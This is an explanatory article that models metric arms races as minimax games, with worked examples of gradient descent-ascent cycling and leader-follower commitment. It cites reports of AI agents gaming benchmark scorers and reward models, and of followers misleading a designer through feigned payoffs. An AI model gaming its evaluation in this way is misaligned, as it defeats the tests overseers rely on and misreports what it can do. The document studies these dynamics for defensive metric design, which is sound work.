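# Cycling and non-convergence in minimax learning as a model of metric arms races

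## The repeated contest between a metric and its optimizer

In a metric arms race, one party scores, ranks or pays others by a number, and the others find ways to raise the number without doing the work it stands for. The first party then changes the measure, and the others look for a way around the new one. This happens between search engines and spammers, between employers and staff on piece rates, and between the builders of AI benchmarks and the developers whose models compete on them. Minimax learning, a part of game theory and optimization, deals with two players who repeatedly adjust their choices, one to lower a shared payoff and the other to raise it. Even when a stable pair of strategies exists, the players can fail to reach it, because simple adjustment rules often make them circle it or move further and further away.

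Web search is one such contest. Search engines rank pages by estimated relevance, and publishers who earn commission on links to shops (affiliate links) have a reason to tune their pages to the ranking instead of testing products. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected results for 7,392 product review queries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They judged that the results most likely showed a constant battle, in which spam enters and leaves as the two sides take turns adjusting, rather than a lasting rise or fall in spam. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking over the study period. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of an update, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again before the next one. There were also some overall trends. Google's results improved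 somewhat over the year, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, and the vocabulary of the pages grew more repetitive on all three engines.

AI benchmarks have a similar history over a shorter period. AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, favoured long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers, and that a correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Two months later, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) showed that length could still be exploited, since length instructions alone moved a different model's corrected score from 23% to 29%.

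Developers follow the same routine in training, where a learned scorer, the reward model, stands in for human judgement. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual treatment as "discover a hacking behavior, patch the reward model, repeat". In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated that routine for benchmarks. One AI agent tries to pass the scoring program without doing the task, another patches the program, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. Each patch tended to expose the next exploit. On KernelBench, a benchmark of fast GPU code, the success rate of attacks already reported by other teams fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. Some contests seem to settle and others continue, so it would help to know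 beforehand whether a given way of revising the metric will make the rounds settle, cycle or diverge.

### Goodhart's law and the two players

Goodhart's law describes the first round of this contest. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the link between those measures and inflation had broken down. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

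A measure can fail in this way even when nobody is working against it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The usual relation between measure and goal may not hold at extreme scores. Intervening on the measure may cut its causal link to the goal. An agent with its own goals may respond to the choice of measure by exploiting it. Only this last, adversarial mechanism involves an opponent who can respond when the measure is revised, and it is the only one the minimax model covers.

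Goodhart's law leaves open what happens after someone repairs a measure. *Loopholes* (Jehiel and Newman, 2009) collects cases of such repairs. When California required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", riders strapped them to their arms, and the state rewrote the law to specify that helmets must be worn on the head. Lincoln Electric paid its stenographers by the keystroke, but returned to fixed wages and supervision after one of them spent her lunch breaks eating with one hand and tapping the handiest key with the other. The paper also presents a model in which contracts cycle between tight and loose. A tight contract stops all cheating, so later employers see none, conclude that cheating is probably impossible, and save money with a looser contract. This cycle comes from lost information, whereas the minimax model can cycle even when both sides see everything, because of how each side responds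 to the other.

The *metric designer* sets or revises the measure. The *optimizer*, which may be a person, a firm or a training algorithm, acts to score well on the current measure. The *gaming gain* is what the optimizer gets by exploiting the measure instead of doing what the designer meant to reward, and the designer wants to keep it as small as possible. If the designer loses exactly what the optimizer gains, the two play a *zero-sum game*. Real contests only partly meet this condition.

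### A two-metric example

In this hypothetical example, with invented numbers, a designer uses one of two metrics, A or B, in each round, and the optimizer prepares to game one of them. The optimizer gains 3 if it games A while A is in use, 1 if it games B while B is in use, and nothing if it has prepared for the metric that is not in use.

| Gaming gain | Designer uses A | Designer uses B |
|---|---|---|
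| Optimizer games A | 3 | 0 |
| Optimizer games B | 0 | 1 |

A *best response* is the option that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The optimizer's best response is to game whichever metric the designer uses, A or B, and the designer's is to use the metric that the optimizer isn't gaming. No cell of the table is stable, because in every cell one of the players would do better by switching.

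Stability needs *mixed strategies*, that is, probability distributions over the options. Let the designer use A with probability $p$ and let the optimizer game A with probability $q$. The expected gaming gain is

$$f(p,q) = 3pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Gaming A earns the optimizer $3p$ against a designer who plays $p$, and gaming B earns $1-p$. These are equal when $p = 1/4$, so the optimizer then has no reason to prefer either exploit. The designer loses $3q$ by using A and $1-q$ by using B, which are equal when $q = 1/4$. The pair $p = q = 1/4$ is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a minimax problem it is also called a saddle point, because the payoff there is at a minimum in $p$ and a maximum in $q$. The optimizer's expected gain at the equilibrium, called the value of the game, is 0.75.

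The optimizer games A, the more lucrative metric, only a quarter of the time because the designer would stop using A if it did so more often. The designer still uses A some of the time, even though it is exploitable, because an optimizer who could count on B would collect 1 in every round.

### Three ways to run the contest

Suppose first that the designer responds to the latest exploit, as most designers do. The optimizer sees each new metric before acting, as anyone can with a published benchmark, and adapts to it. The designer starts with A, and the optimizer games it and gains 3. The designer switches to B, where the exploit for A is worthless, but the optimizer switches too and gains 1. The designer's best response to an optimizer that games B is A, so the designer switches back and the optimizer's gain returns to 3. Each revision is a correct response to the exploit that prompted it,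 yet the optimizer gains an average of 2 per round.

A designer who always uses B loses 1 per round. If the designer instead picks the metric at random each round, choosing A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise, and hides the choice until the optimizer has committed, the average loss is 0.75 per round, whatever the optimizer does.

| Policy | Gaming gain by round | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the latest exploit | 3, 1, 3, 1, … | 2 |
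| Keep B for ever | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| Hidden draw, A with probability 1/4 | varies with the draw | 0.75 |

Revising the metric to answer the latest exploit thus does worse here than not revising it. The particular numbers matter little. If gaming A gains $a$ and gaming B gains $b$, both positive, the same steps give a mean gain from gaming of $(a+b)/2$ for answering the latest exploit, the smaller of $a$ and $b$ for keeping the less exploitable metric, and $ab/(a+b)$ for the best hidden draw. The hidden draw always gives the smallest gain. Answering the latest exploit never beats keeping the less exploitable metric, and ties with it only when $a = b$.

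Timing matters much more. If both sides move at once, each responding to the other's previous move, the gains are 3, 0, 1, 0 and the mean falls to 1, the same as for keeping B. If the designer can change the metric after the optimizer has committed, gaming gains nothing. Secrecy matters as much for the random policy. An optimizer who sees the draw before acting will game whichever metric came up, so the mean gain rises to $\tfrac14\cdot 3 + \tfrac34\cdot 1 = 1.5$, which is worse for the designer than keeping B. The example also leaves out the burden of revising the metric and any difference in how well A and B measure honest work. A designer may have good reasons to accept some extra gaming to avoid revisions or to use the better measure.

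### Measuring a record of play

Each round of a contest produces a pair of strategies. The *last iterate* is the pair from the latest round. The *average iterate* is the mean of the strategies over all rounds so far, so a designer who has used A in half of them has an average of $p = 1/2$. People today face only the metric in the last iterate, but many of the classical guarantees apply to the average.

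*Regret* compares a player's results with those of its best single fixed strategy over the same record. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, define it as the most that one fixed choice would have earned in total, less what the player did earn. If the player chose $s_t$ in round $t$, and any choice $s$ would have paid $g_t(s)$ in that round, the regret after $T$ rounds is

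$$R_T = \max_{s}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,g_t(s) - g_t(s_t)\,\bigr].$$

The designer's payoff is the negative of the gaming gain. Over 100 rounds in which the designer answers the latest exploit and the optimizer moves second, the designer loses 200. The optimizer gamed B in 50 of those rounds, so a designer who used B throughout would have lost 50 against the same moves. The designer's regret is therefore 150. This overstates the loss the designer could have avoided, because the formula holds the opponent's moves fixed. A real optimizer would have noticed that B was staying and gamed it every round, for a total loss of 100.

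The *duality gap* measures distance from equilibrium. It is the amount that the two players together could gain by best-responding to the current pair:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \max_{q'} f(p,q') - \min_{p'} f(p',q).$$

*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gap is never negative and is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the two-metric example, the gap equals $\max(3p,\,1-p) - \min(3q,\,1-q)$. It is 3 in each round that uses A, 1 in each round that uses B, and 0 at $p = q = 1/4$. The last iterate of the back-and-forth contest therefore never comes near equilibrium.

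Its average does no better, since over the 100 rounds each player has chosen A half the time, and at $p = q = 1/2$ the gap is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. Cai and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game the gap of the average iterate equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds. The designer's regret is 150. The optimizer's is −50, since it earned 200 by moving second and would have earned 150 with its best fixed choice, gaming A throughout. The regrets sum to 100, and dividing by 100 rounds gives the gap of 1. If both players instead use learning rules whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average must approach equilibrium. The last iterate can still cycle, because the identity constrains only the average.

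Players can avoid replying only to the latest move by keeping a *pool of past opponents*, a stored set of earlier metrics or exploits against which they train or test new ones. If the designer in the example keeps both exploits in the pool and judges each metric by its worst result against them, the worst loss is 3 under A and 1 under B, so the designer stays with B. This ends the switching, although the loss of 1 is still above the equilibrium value of 0.75.

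Another is to move in small steps. *Gradient descent-ascent* (GDA) is the rule by which one player steps down the gradient of the shared payoff and the other steps up. With step size $\eta$ the rule reads

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}(p_t,q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}(p_t,q_t).$$

So the designer shifts a little probability away from the metric that is costing more, and the optimizer shifts a little towards the exploit that is paying more. This sounds as if it should calm the contest. But the payoff of the example can also take the form

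$$f(p,q) = \tfrac34 + 4\left(p-\tfrac14\right)\left(q-\tfrac14\right),$$

a constant plus a multiple of the product $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the players' distances from equilibrium. That product is the textbook case on which, as Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, explain, GDA with ordinary step sizes diverges or circles.

Circling can be described more exactly as *recurrence*, which means that play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it started. In the simplest case, the designer answers every exploit, the optimizer answers every revision, and they return to metric A and its exploit every second round. In games with continuous strategies, play may not return exactly to its starting point, and the time between returns can be long.

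## Deciding whether a real contest fits the game

The minimax model requires an opponent, so the first question is whether anyone is exploiting the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant describe metrics that fail without anyone exploiting them. A regulator who sites windmills by past wind speeds may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who coaches pupils in general test-taking probably weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests. In both cases, the person relying on the measure has changed the relationship it depends on, and nobody has a reason to counteract a fix.

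An opponent can be hard to tell from such accidents. Agents can work through the same mechanisms, for instance by making the errors of an imperfect measure worse, so the statistical form of a failure doesn't show whether an opponent caused it. A better sign is that someone profits from the gap between score and goal, and changes course when the designer revises the measure. Several parties can also spoil a measure without any conflict. The blog post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* tentatively lists such failures, including cases in which individually harmless influences together push a system into an extreme state, and cases in which parties with compatible goals get in each other's way. These problems call for coordination, but a designer using a minimax model would guard against a nonexistent opponent.

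### What each side controls

If there is an opponent, the next step is to list what each player can change and the penalty for changing it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, do this for spam filtering. The email provider chooses the weights of the filter. The senders choose how to alter their messages, and their penalty grows with the distance between the altered message and the original. Without a penalty or limit, a spammer could turn any message into one the filter accepts.

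The same model treats all senders, legitimate and abusive, as one player, so it leaves out competition among them. This is a bigger simplification for benchmarks than for spam because developers compete for rank. One developer's exploit may hurt its rivals more than it hurts the benchmark's maintainer, and a two-player game cannot represent that harm.

### Whether the payoffs are opposed

The most serious objection to the zero-sum model is that designers and optimizers are rarely strict opponents. The designer wants good work, the optimizer wants a reward, and honest work can satisfy both. Brückner and Scheffer similarly argue that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, so a provider who plays minimax is often too pessimistic.

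Their experiments with spam filters give some idea of how much the zero-sum assumption matters. They trained the filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, drawn from the oldest 4,000 in each of four email collections, and tested them on later mail. The zero-sum filter assumed a sender trying to do the most damage. Another filter assumed a sender who only wanted the mail delivered, and it did significantly better than the zero-sum filter in 48 comparisons and worse in 9. The zero-sum filter did better than ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the sender's response, in 29 comparisons and worse in none. Assuming a zero-sum opponent therefore worked better than ignoring the sender's response, but not as well as modeling the sender's actual interests. The test mail came from archives, though, so no spammer was responding to these filters.

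The two-metric example tests the objection more directly. Suppose the optimizer can also work honestly, which gives it a gain of 0.8 under either metric and the designer a loss of 0. Each cell below gives the optimizer's gain, then the designer's loss.

| | Designer uses A | Designer uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer games A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Optimizer games B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Optimizer works honestly | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 |

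If the designer uses A with probability $p$ and hides the draw, the two exploits still earn $3p$ and $1-p$ on average. Honest work is a best response when it earns at least as much as either:

$$0.8 \ge 3p \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \ge 1-p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 0.2 \le p \le 0.267.$$

Inside this range the designer loses nothing, compared with 0.75 in the zero-sum game. A designer who always uses B has $p = 0$. Gaming B then earns 1, which is more than honest work earns, so the designer still loses 1 per round.

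The zero-sum model therefore overstates the loss, as the objection says. But the designer can still use the model's equilibrium mix, $p = 1/4$, because it lies inside the range. The same mix works for values of honest work other than 0.8. If honest work is worth $h$, the range runs from $1-h$ to $h/3$. When $h$ is at least 0.75, the value of the original game, this range exists and always contains $1/4$. When $h$ is smaller, the optimizer games the metric whatever mix the designer chooses, and $1/4$ again keeps the loss lowest. If $h$ is 1 or more, the designer can stop randomizing and use B alone, since honesty is then a best response.

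Adding the honest option doesn't stop the cycling either. Honest work is never the best response to a single metric that the optimizer can see, because gaming A earns 3 and gaming B earns 1. If the designer switches metrics after every exploit, the optimizer's gains still alternate between 3 and 1.

### Who moves first and what the optimizer sees

In simultaneous play, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In leader-follower play, also called Stackelberg play, one side commits first and the other sees that choice before responding. According to Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, playing a simultaneous equilibrium is rational only if the players act at the same time, know each other's objectives and options, each try to do the best they can by their own objective, and face a single equilibrium. Leader-follower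 play is a better description when a spammer can learn about the filter before writing the message, but assuming that the spammer knows everything is usually too pessimistic, since providers don't publish their defences in full.

When each side must pick one fixed option, as in the first rounds of the two-metric example, order matters a great deal. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use the name *global minimax point* for the leader's best choice together with the follower's best reply. If $x$ is the designer's choice and $y$ the optimizer's, the designer minimizes

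$$\phi(x) = \max_{y} f(x,y).$$

Such a point always exists when the payoff is continuous and the options form closed, bounded sets. An equilibrium in fixed choices may not.

Designers usually adjust the metric they have instead of searching through all possible ones. For this situation Jin and colleagues define a *local minimax point*, where no small revision helps the designer once the optimizer has made its own small adjustment in reply. One of their examples is

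$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2.$$

The starting point $x = y = 0$, where the payoff is 0, is a local minimax point but not an equilibrium. If the optimizer stayed at $y = 0$, any revision by the designer would lower the payoff to $-x^2$, which looks like an improvement. But the optimizer's best reply, $y = 5x/2$, raises the payoff to $5.25x^2$. A designer who anticipates this reply stays at $x = 0$, while one who judges the revision by the optimizer's current behaviour moves away.

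As Jin and colleagues note, the order stops mattering if the players can use mixed strategies. The two-metric game is worth 0.75 whether the designer announces a mix first or second. This holds only if the follower sees just the probabilities. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a distribution from randomly drawing an option to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the result before acting. A benchmark maintainer could publish both metrics and the probability of using each, close submissions, and only then make the draw. If the result leaks early, the honest option no longer prevents gaming either, since gaming the drawn metric yields more than 0.8.

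Committing to the best mix makes no difference to the leader's payoff in a zero-sum game, but it can help when the players' interests partly coincide. In one of Conitzer's examples, the leader earns 1 in simultaneous play, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to a mix. He also discusses security games, in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker picks a target. Under a mild condition, any best mix for the defender to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy in simultaneous play. A designer who spot-checks submissions is in a similar position, so they may not need to know whether the optimizers have worked out the odds of being checked.

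A mix meant to encourage honest work can fail at the edges of the range from 0.2 to 0.267, where the optimizer is indifferent between honesty and one of the exploits. Suppose that A is slightly more expensive to run than B. The designer's cheapest choice in the range is then $p = 0.2$, where gaming B also earns 0.8, and the designer loses 0.8 if the optimizer settles the tie by gaming. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for almost all payoffs, a leader whose best commitment requires randomizing faces such a tie, because the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The designer can avoid the tie by staying slightly inside the range.

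The optimizer also has to know the odds. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal commitment can be far from ideal when the follower has seen only a limited number of draws. With $p = 0.233$, the middle of the range, an optimizer who estimates the odds from the last 20 draws sees a frequency inside the range only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes roughly 600 draws. Publishing the odds is much quicker if the optimizer believes them.

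The designer has to know what honest work is worth to the optimizer, which is hard to learn by observation. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can mislead the leader by responding as if its payoffs were different, and that it can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for it. In the example, an optimizer could work honestly while the designer tries out B, let the designer conclude that honest work is worth more than 1 to it, and start gaming B once the designer has dropped A.

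*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that if one side updates much more often than the other, the slower side becomes the leader. If a provider retrains its filter every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the spammers have to plan for how the filter will respond rather than for the current filter. In the honest-work example, an optimizer that leads expects 0 from either exploit and 0.8 from honest work, so fast revision favours honest work. The paper also finds that with logistic regression both sides can prefer the optimizer to lead, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

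Some contests have no clear leader. In web search, spam gradually returned between Google's ranking updates, so neither side clearly adapted much faster than the other.

### Whether the set of metrics is fixed or growing

The payoff table assumes that each player has a fixed set of options, though the players may not have used all of them yet. For example, a spam filter's weights can take infinitely many values, all of which belong to the game from the start.

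A payoff table drawn up beforehand would not include a new kind of exploit. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss one example, the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In their account, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator's model left out or treated as constant.

Suppose the optimizer in the two-metric example discovers an exploit C that earns 0.9 under either metric. No mix of A and B can now keep the designer's loss below 0.9, and honest work, which earns 0.8, is no longer a best response to any mix. In a zero-sum game, adding an exploit never lowers the value, and adding a metric never raises it. The equilibrium may therefore keep moving, and the designer may revise the metrics many times in response to new exploits without any cycling.

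The model works best when the same exploits keep returning. AlpacaEval comes close, since answer length remained exploitable after the correction for it. The automated attack-and-repair loops on agent benchmarks fit less well because they often turned up new exploits.

### A checklist

A contest may pass only some of these checks. The designer can then often repair the model by adding an honest option, fixing the order of moves or recalculating when a new exploit appears.

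| Check | Model applies | Applies in part | Misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the metric fails | Someone profits and responds to revisions | Gaming is one cause among several | Noise, extreme scores or the designer's own intervention explain the failure |
| Payoffs | The optimizer gains what the designer loses | Honest work serves both, but gaming a visible metric pays more | Honest work already pays more than gaming the least exploitable metric |
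| Order and secrecy | The optimizer commits before it can see the draw | The optimizer sees the metric, and the designer compares fixed metrics by their worst case | The designer relies on a random draw that the optimizer can see |
| Options | Both sides choose from a stable set | New exploits appear now and then | Almost every revision meets a new kind of exploit |

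## Computing the path when both sides take small gradient steps

When a contest fits the model, we can compute the path of play from its payoff table and the rule each side uses to revise its strategy. The simplest rule for gradual revision is gradient descent-ascent. In the two-metric example, play never settles under this rule. It spirals away from the equilibrium if both sides update at once and circles it if they take turns.

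### The example in textbook form

As before, $x = p - \tfrac14$ and $y = q - \tfrac14$ are the players' distances from equilibrium. A positive $x$ means that the designer uses A too often, and a positive $y$ means that the optimizer games A too often. In these terms the payoff is

$$f = \tfrac34 + 4xy.$$

The constant has no effect on the gradients, and the 4 only changes the speed. GDA with step size $\eta$ on the example is therefore the same as GDA with step size $4\eta$ on the textbook problem, in which one player picks $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. The gradients of $f$ are $4y$ in the designer's direction and $4x$ in the optimizer's, so

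$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 4\eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 4\eta\,x_t.$$

The numbers below use $\eta = 0.025$, so $4\eta = 0.1$. If the optimizer games A ten percentage points too often, the designer cuts its use of A by one point in the next round.

Other payoffs give the same problem. If the gains are $a$ and $b$ instead of 3 and 1, the equilibrium is at $p = q = b/(a+b)$ and the coefficient of $xy$ is $a+b$ instead of 4. Larger gains from exploits therefore make the players react more strongly and cycle faster.

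### Continuous adjustment gives a circle

Suppose first that revisions are so small and frequent that play moves continuously. The updates become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -4y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 4x,$$

and the squared distance from equilibrium doesn't change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x^2+y^2\right) = 2x(-4y) + 2y(4x) = 0.$$

Starting from $x = r$, $y = 0$, the path is the circle $x = r\cos 4t$, $y = r\sin 4t$, and a full turn takes $2\pi/4 \approx 1.57$ units of time. With $\eta = 0.025$, one unit of time is 40 rounds, so a full turn takes about 63 rounds.

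If the players start at $p = 0.35$ and $q = 0.25$, the designer is overusing A. The optimizer shifts towards gaming A, and the designer starts to use A less. After a quarter turn, the designer has reached its equilibrium mix, $p = 0.25$, but $q$ has risen to 0.35. A still gives the designer a higher loss than B, so the designer keeps reducing $p$ until it reaches 0.15. The optimizer is then back at $q = 0.25$ and moving towards B, which is now the overused metric. Each player reaches its own equilibrium strategy when the other is furthest from equilibrium, so it has a reason to keep moving.

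The designer may not notice the cycling in its losses. On a circle of radius 0.1, the expected gaming gain stays between 0.73 and 0.77 and averages 0.75, the value of the game, over a full turn, while the duality gap moves between 0.1 and 0.42. The danger is that the optimizer could suddenly abandon the gradual rule. If it did so when $p = 0.35$ and gamed A outright, it would gain 1.05.

### Simultaneous updates spiral outward

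With steps of finite size, squaring and adding the two updates gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = \left(1 + 16\eta^2\right)\left(x_t^2 + y_t^2\right).$$

The cross terms cancel, and the factor is above 1 for every nonzero step size. With $\eta = 0.025$ it is 1.01, so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, in each round. The path turns by $\arctan 0.1 \approx 0.0997$ radians per round, so a full turn again takes about 63 rounds and increases the distance by about 37%.

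The edges $p = 0$ and $q = 0$ both lie 0.25 from the equilibrium. A start at distance 0.1 reaches that distance after

$$\frac{\ln(0.25/0.1)}{\ln\sqrt{1.01}} \approx 184$$

rounds, or nearly three turns. Halving the step size slows the escape but doesn't prevent it. Play then needs about 734 rounds and almost six turns to get equally far.

The discrete path moves outward because each step follows a straight line along the tangent and so ends outside the circle that the continuous path follows, as Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. In *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) calculate the size of this error for games in general by looking for a continuous motion that follows the discrete steps more closely than the original. In the example, their correction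 adds $8\eta x$ to the designer's speed and $8\eta y$ to the optimizer's, which pushes the path straight outward. At $\eta = 0.025$ it increases the distance by 0.5% per round, which matches the direct calculation.

### Alternating updates stay on a closed orbit

Designers and optimizers often take turns instead. The designer revises the metric, and the optimizer responds to the revision:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 4\eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 4\eta\,x_{t+1}.$$

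The only change is that the optimizer now uses $x_{t+1}$ where it used $x_t$ before. Bailey and colleagues prove that a slightly altered version of the squared distance, which they call a perturbed energy, then stays constant. In the example it is

$$E = x^2 + y^2 - 4\eta\,xy.$$

We can check this by multiplying out the change in each square. The designer's update changes $x^2$ by $-4\eta\,y_t(x_{t+1}+x_t)$, and the optimizer's changes $y^2$ by $4\eta\,x_{t+1}(y_{t+1}+y_t)$. These add up to $4\eta\,(x_{t+1}y_{t+1} - x_t y_t)$, which the change in the last term of $E$ cancels exactly, so $E$ stays constant.

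Play therefore stays on an ellipse that is nearly a circle. If it starts at $x = 0.1$, $y = 0$, its distance from equilibrium stays between 0.098 and 0.103 however long the contest lasts. In Rosca and colleagues' terms, the player who moves first still drifts outward, but the player who responds drifts inward at the same rate.

| | Continuous | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds per turn | 63 | 63 | 63 |
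| Distance after 184 rounds, from 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.098 to 0.103 |
| Area covered by a patch of starting points | constant | grows 1% per round | constant |

The last row shows why Bailey and colleagues can prove recurrence for games with many more than two options. Each half of an alternating round slides points parallel to one player's axes and leaves the volume of any patch of starting points unchanged. Henri Poincaré proved that a motion that preserves volume and stays bounded is recurrent from almost every starting point. In the example, play returns to within 0.002 of its start after 63 rounds.

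The orbit stays bounded only if the steps are small enough, which in the example means $\eta$ must be below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the distance can grow without limit. Such steps would be far too large for probabilities anyway.

Bailey and colleagues also show that when players alternate updates, one who uses gradient steps has bounded regret whatever the opponent does, even if the game isn't zero-sum. They count each of the opponent's strategies twice, because the player faces it both before and after updating. Counted this way, the regret against any fixed choice is at most the squared distance from the starting strategy to that choice, divided by the step size. A designer who starts at $p = 0.35$ with $\eta = 0.025$ has a total regret of at most 16.9, however many rounds are played, whereas the designer who answered each exploit by switching metrics had a regret of 150 after 100 rounds.

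In the earlier contest, the optimizer gained 2 per round by moving second, instead of 0.75. With small alternating steps, starting from a distance of 0.1, it gains about 0.751 on average. Small steps therefore remove nearly all of the loss from answering the latest exploit, although the metric in use keeps changing.

### What happens at the edges

The outward spiral eventually takes the probabilities outside their valid range of 0 to 1. Starting from $p = 0.35$, $q = 0.25$, the simultaneous formula first gives a negative $p$ in round 216. If each player stops at the edge until its gradient points back inside, the spiral ends, but play still doesn't approach equilibrium. It runs along $p = 0$ for a few rounds, leaves, meets $q = 0$, leaves again and repeats the loop, always at a distance between 0.25 and about 0.31 from equilibrium. In each loop, the designer drops metric A completely and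 then brings it back.

An alternating contest that starts further out also hits the edges, but with a different result. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, computed such paths for rock-paper-scissors and found that play first loses energy each time it hits the edge, then circles inside without touching the edge again. They prove that the energy never rises when the equilibrium uses every option and the steps are small enough; $\eta = 0.025$ is small enough in the example. The last iterate keeps circling, while the average iterate approaches equilibrium at a rate proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds.

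If the equilibrium leaves some options unused, such as a metric too exploitable to be worth keeping, the path is less regular. Play tends to drop those options but can start using them again. For this case, Nan and colleagues prove the same convergence rate for the average only when play starts close to equilibrium. They also ran both rules for a million rounds on random payoff tables of up to 60 by 120 options, with a constant step size of 0.01. The average under alternating GDA converged at roughly the predicted rate, while simultaneous GDA failed to converge.

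### Why a different step size doesn't help

A designer might hope to end the cycling by revising more cautiously, by outpacing the optimizer, or by making smaller and smaller revisions. Shugart and Altschuler prove that none of these makes GDA converge on the textbook problem without edges. Let the designer use step size $\alpha_t$ and the optimizer $\beta_t$ in round $t$. One round of simultaneous updates on $xy$ multiplies the pair $(x, y)$ by the matrix

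$$U_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\alpha_t \\ \beta_t & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det U_t = 1 + \alpha_t\beta_t.$$

The determinant is the factor by which the round changes the area of a patch of starting points. If all those points are to converge to the equilibrium, the area must shrink to zero. Their lemma covers three types of schedule:

- If no step size is ever negative, the determinant is never below 1 and the area can't shrink.
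- If the two players always use equal steps, the determinant is $1 + \alpha_t^2$, again at least 1, even when some of the steps are negative.
- If both step sizes stay constant, equal or not, the repeated matrix has the eigenvalues $1 \pm i\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$, at least one of which has size 1 or more. Repeating the round therefore can't bring every start to zero.

Alternating play belongs to the first type because it amounts to setting one player's step to zero in each half-round. The same failure occurs in every bilinear game (one whose payoff is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed) unless the two strategies don't interact.

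So outpacing the optimizer doesn't help. If the designer's step is four times as large and the optimizer's a quarter as large, $\alpha\beta$ is unchanged, and so are the time per turn and the rate of growth. The only change is that the path stretches in the designer's direction. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't help either. With $\eta_t = 0.025/t$ in the two-metric example, play slows until it looks settled, but its distance from equilibrium never falls and grows by 0.8% in total. Schedules that do converge must vary over time, differ between the players and include some negative steps, in which a player deliberately moves the wrong way.

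### The eigenvalue test

Most payoffs are not simple products, but near an equilibrium a linear approximation to the gradients is often enough to predict what small steps will do. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) sets out the test for a type of image generator trained as a two-player game. The simplest model of these generators, the Dirac-GAN, has the same bilinear form. The steps for a metric contest are as follows.

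1. Write down each player's gradient of its own loss. The designer's loss is $f$ and the optimizer's is $-f$, so together they form the joint gradient field $v = (\partial f/\partial x,\; -\partial f/\partial y)$. Both players move against it.
2. Find the point where both gradients are zero.
3. Differentiate $v$ with respect to all the strategies at that point. The result is the Jacobian, which for one variable per player is

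$$J = \begin{pmatrix} f_{xx} & f_{xy} \\ -f_{xy} & -f_{yy} \end{pmatrix},$$

where the subscripts mark second derivatives.

4. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $J$. A positive real part attracts play to the point and a negative one repels it. An imaginary part makes play rotate, at a speed equal to its size.

In the two-metric example, $f_{xy} = 4$ and the other second derivatives are zero. The eigenvalues are $\pm 4i$, which means rotation at a speed of 4 and no attraction.

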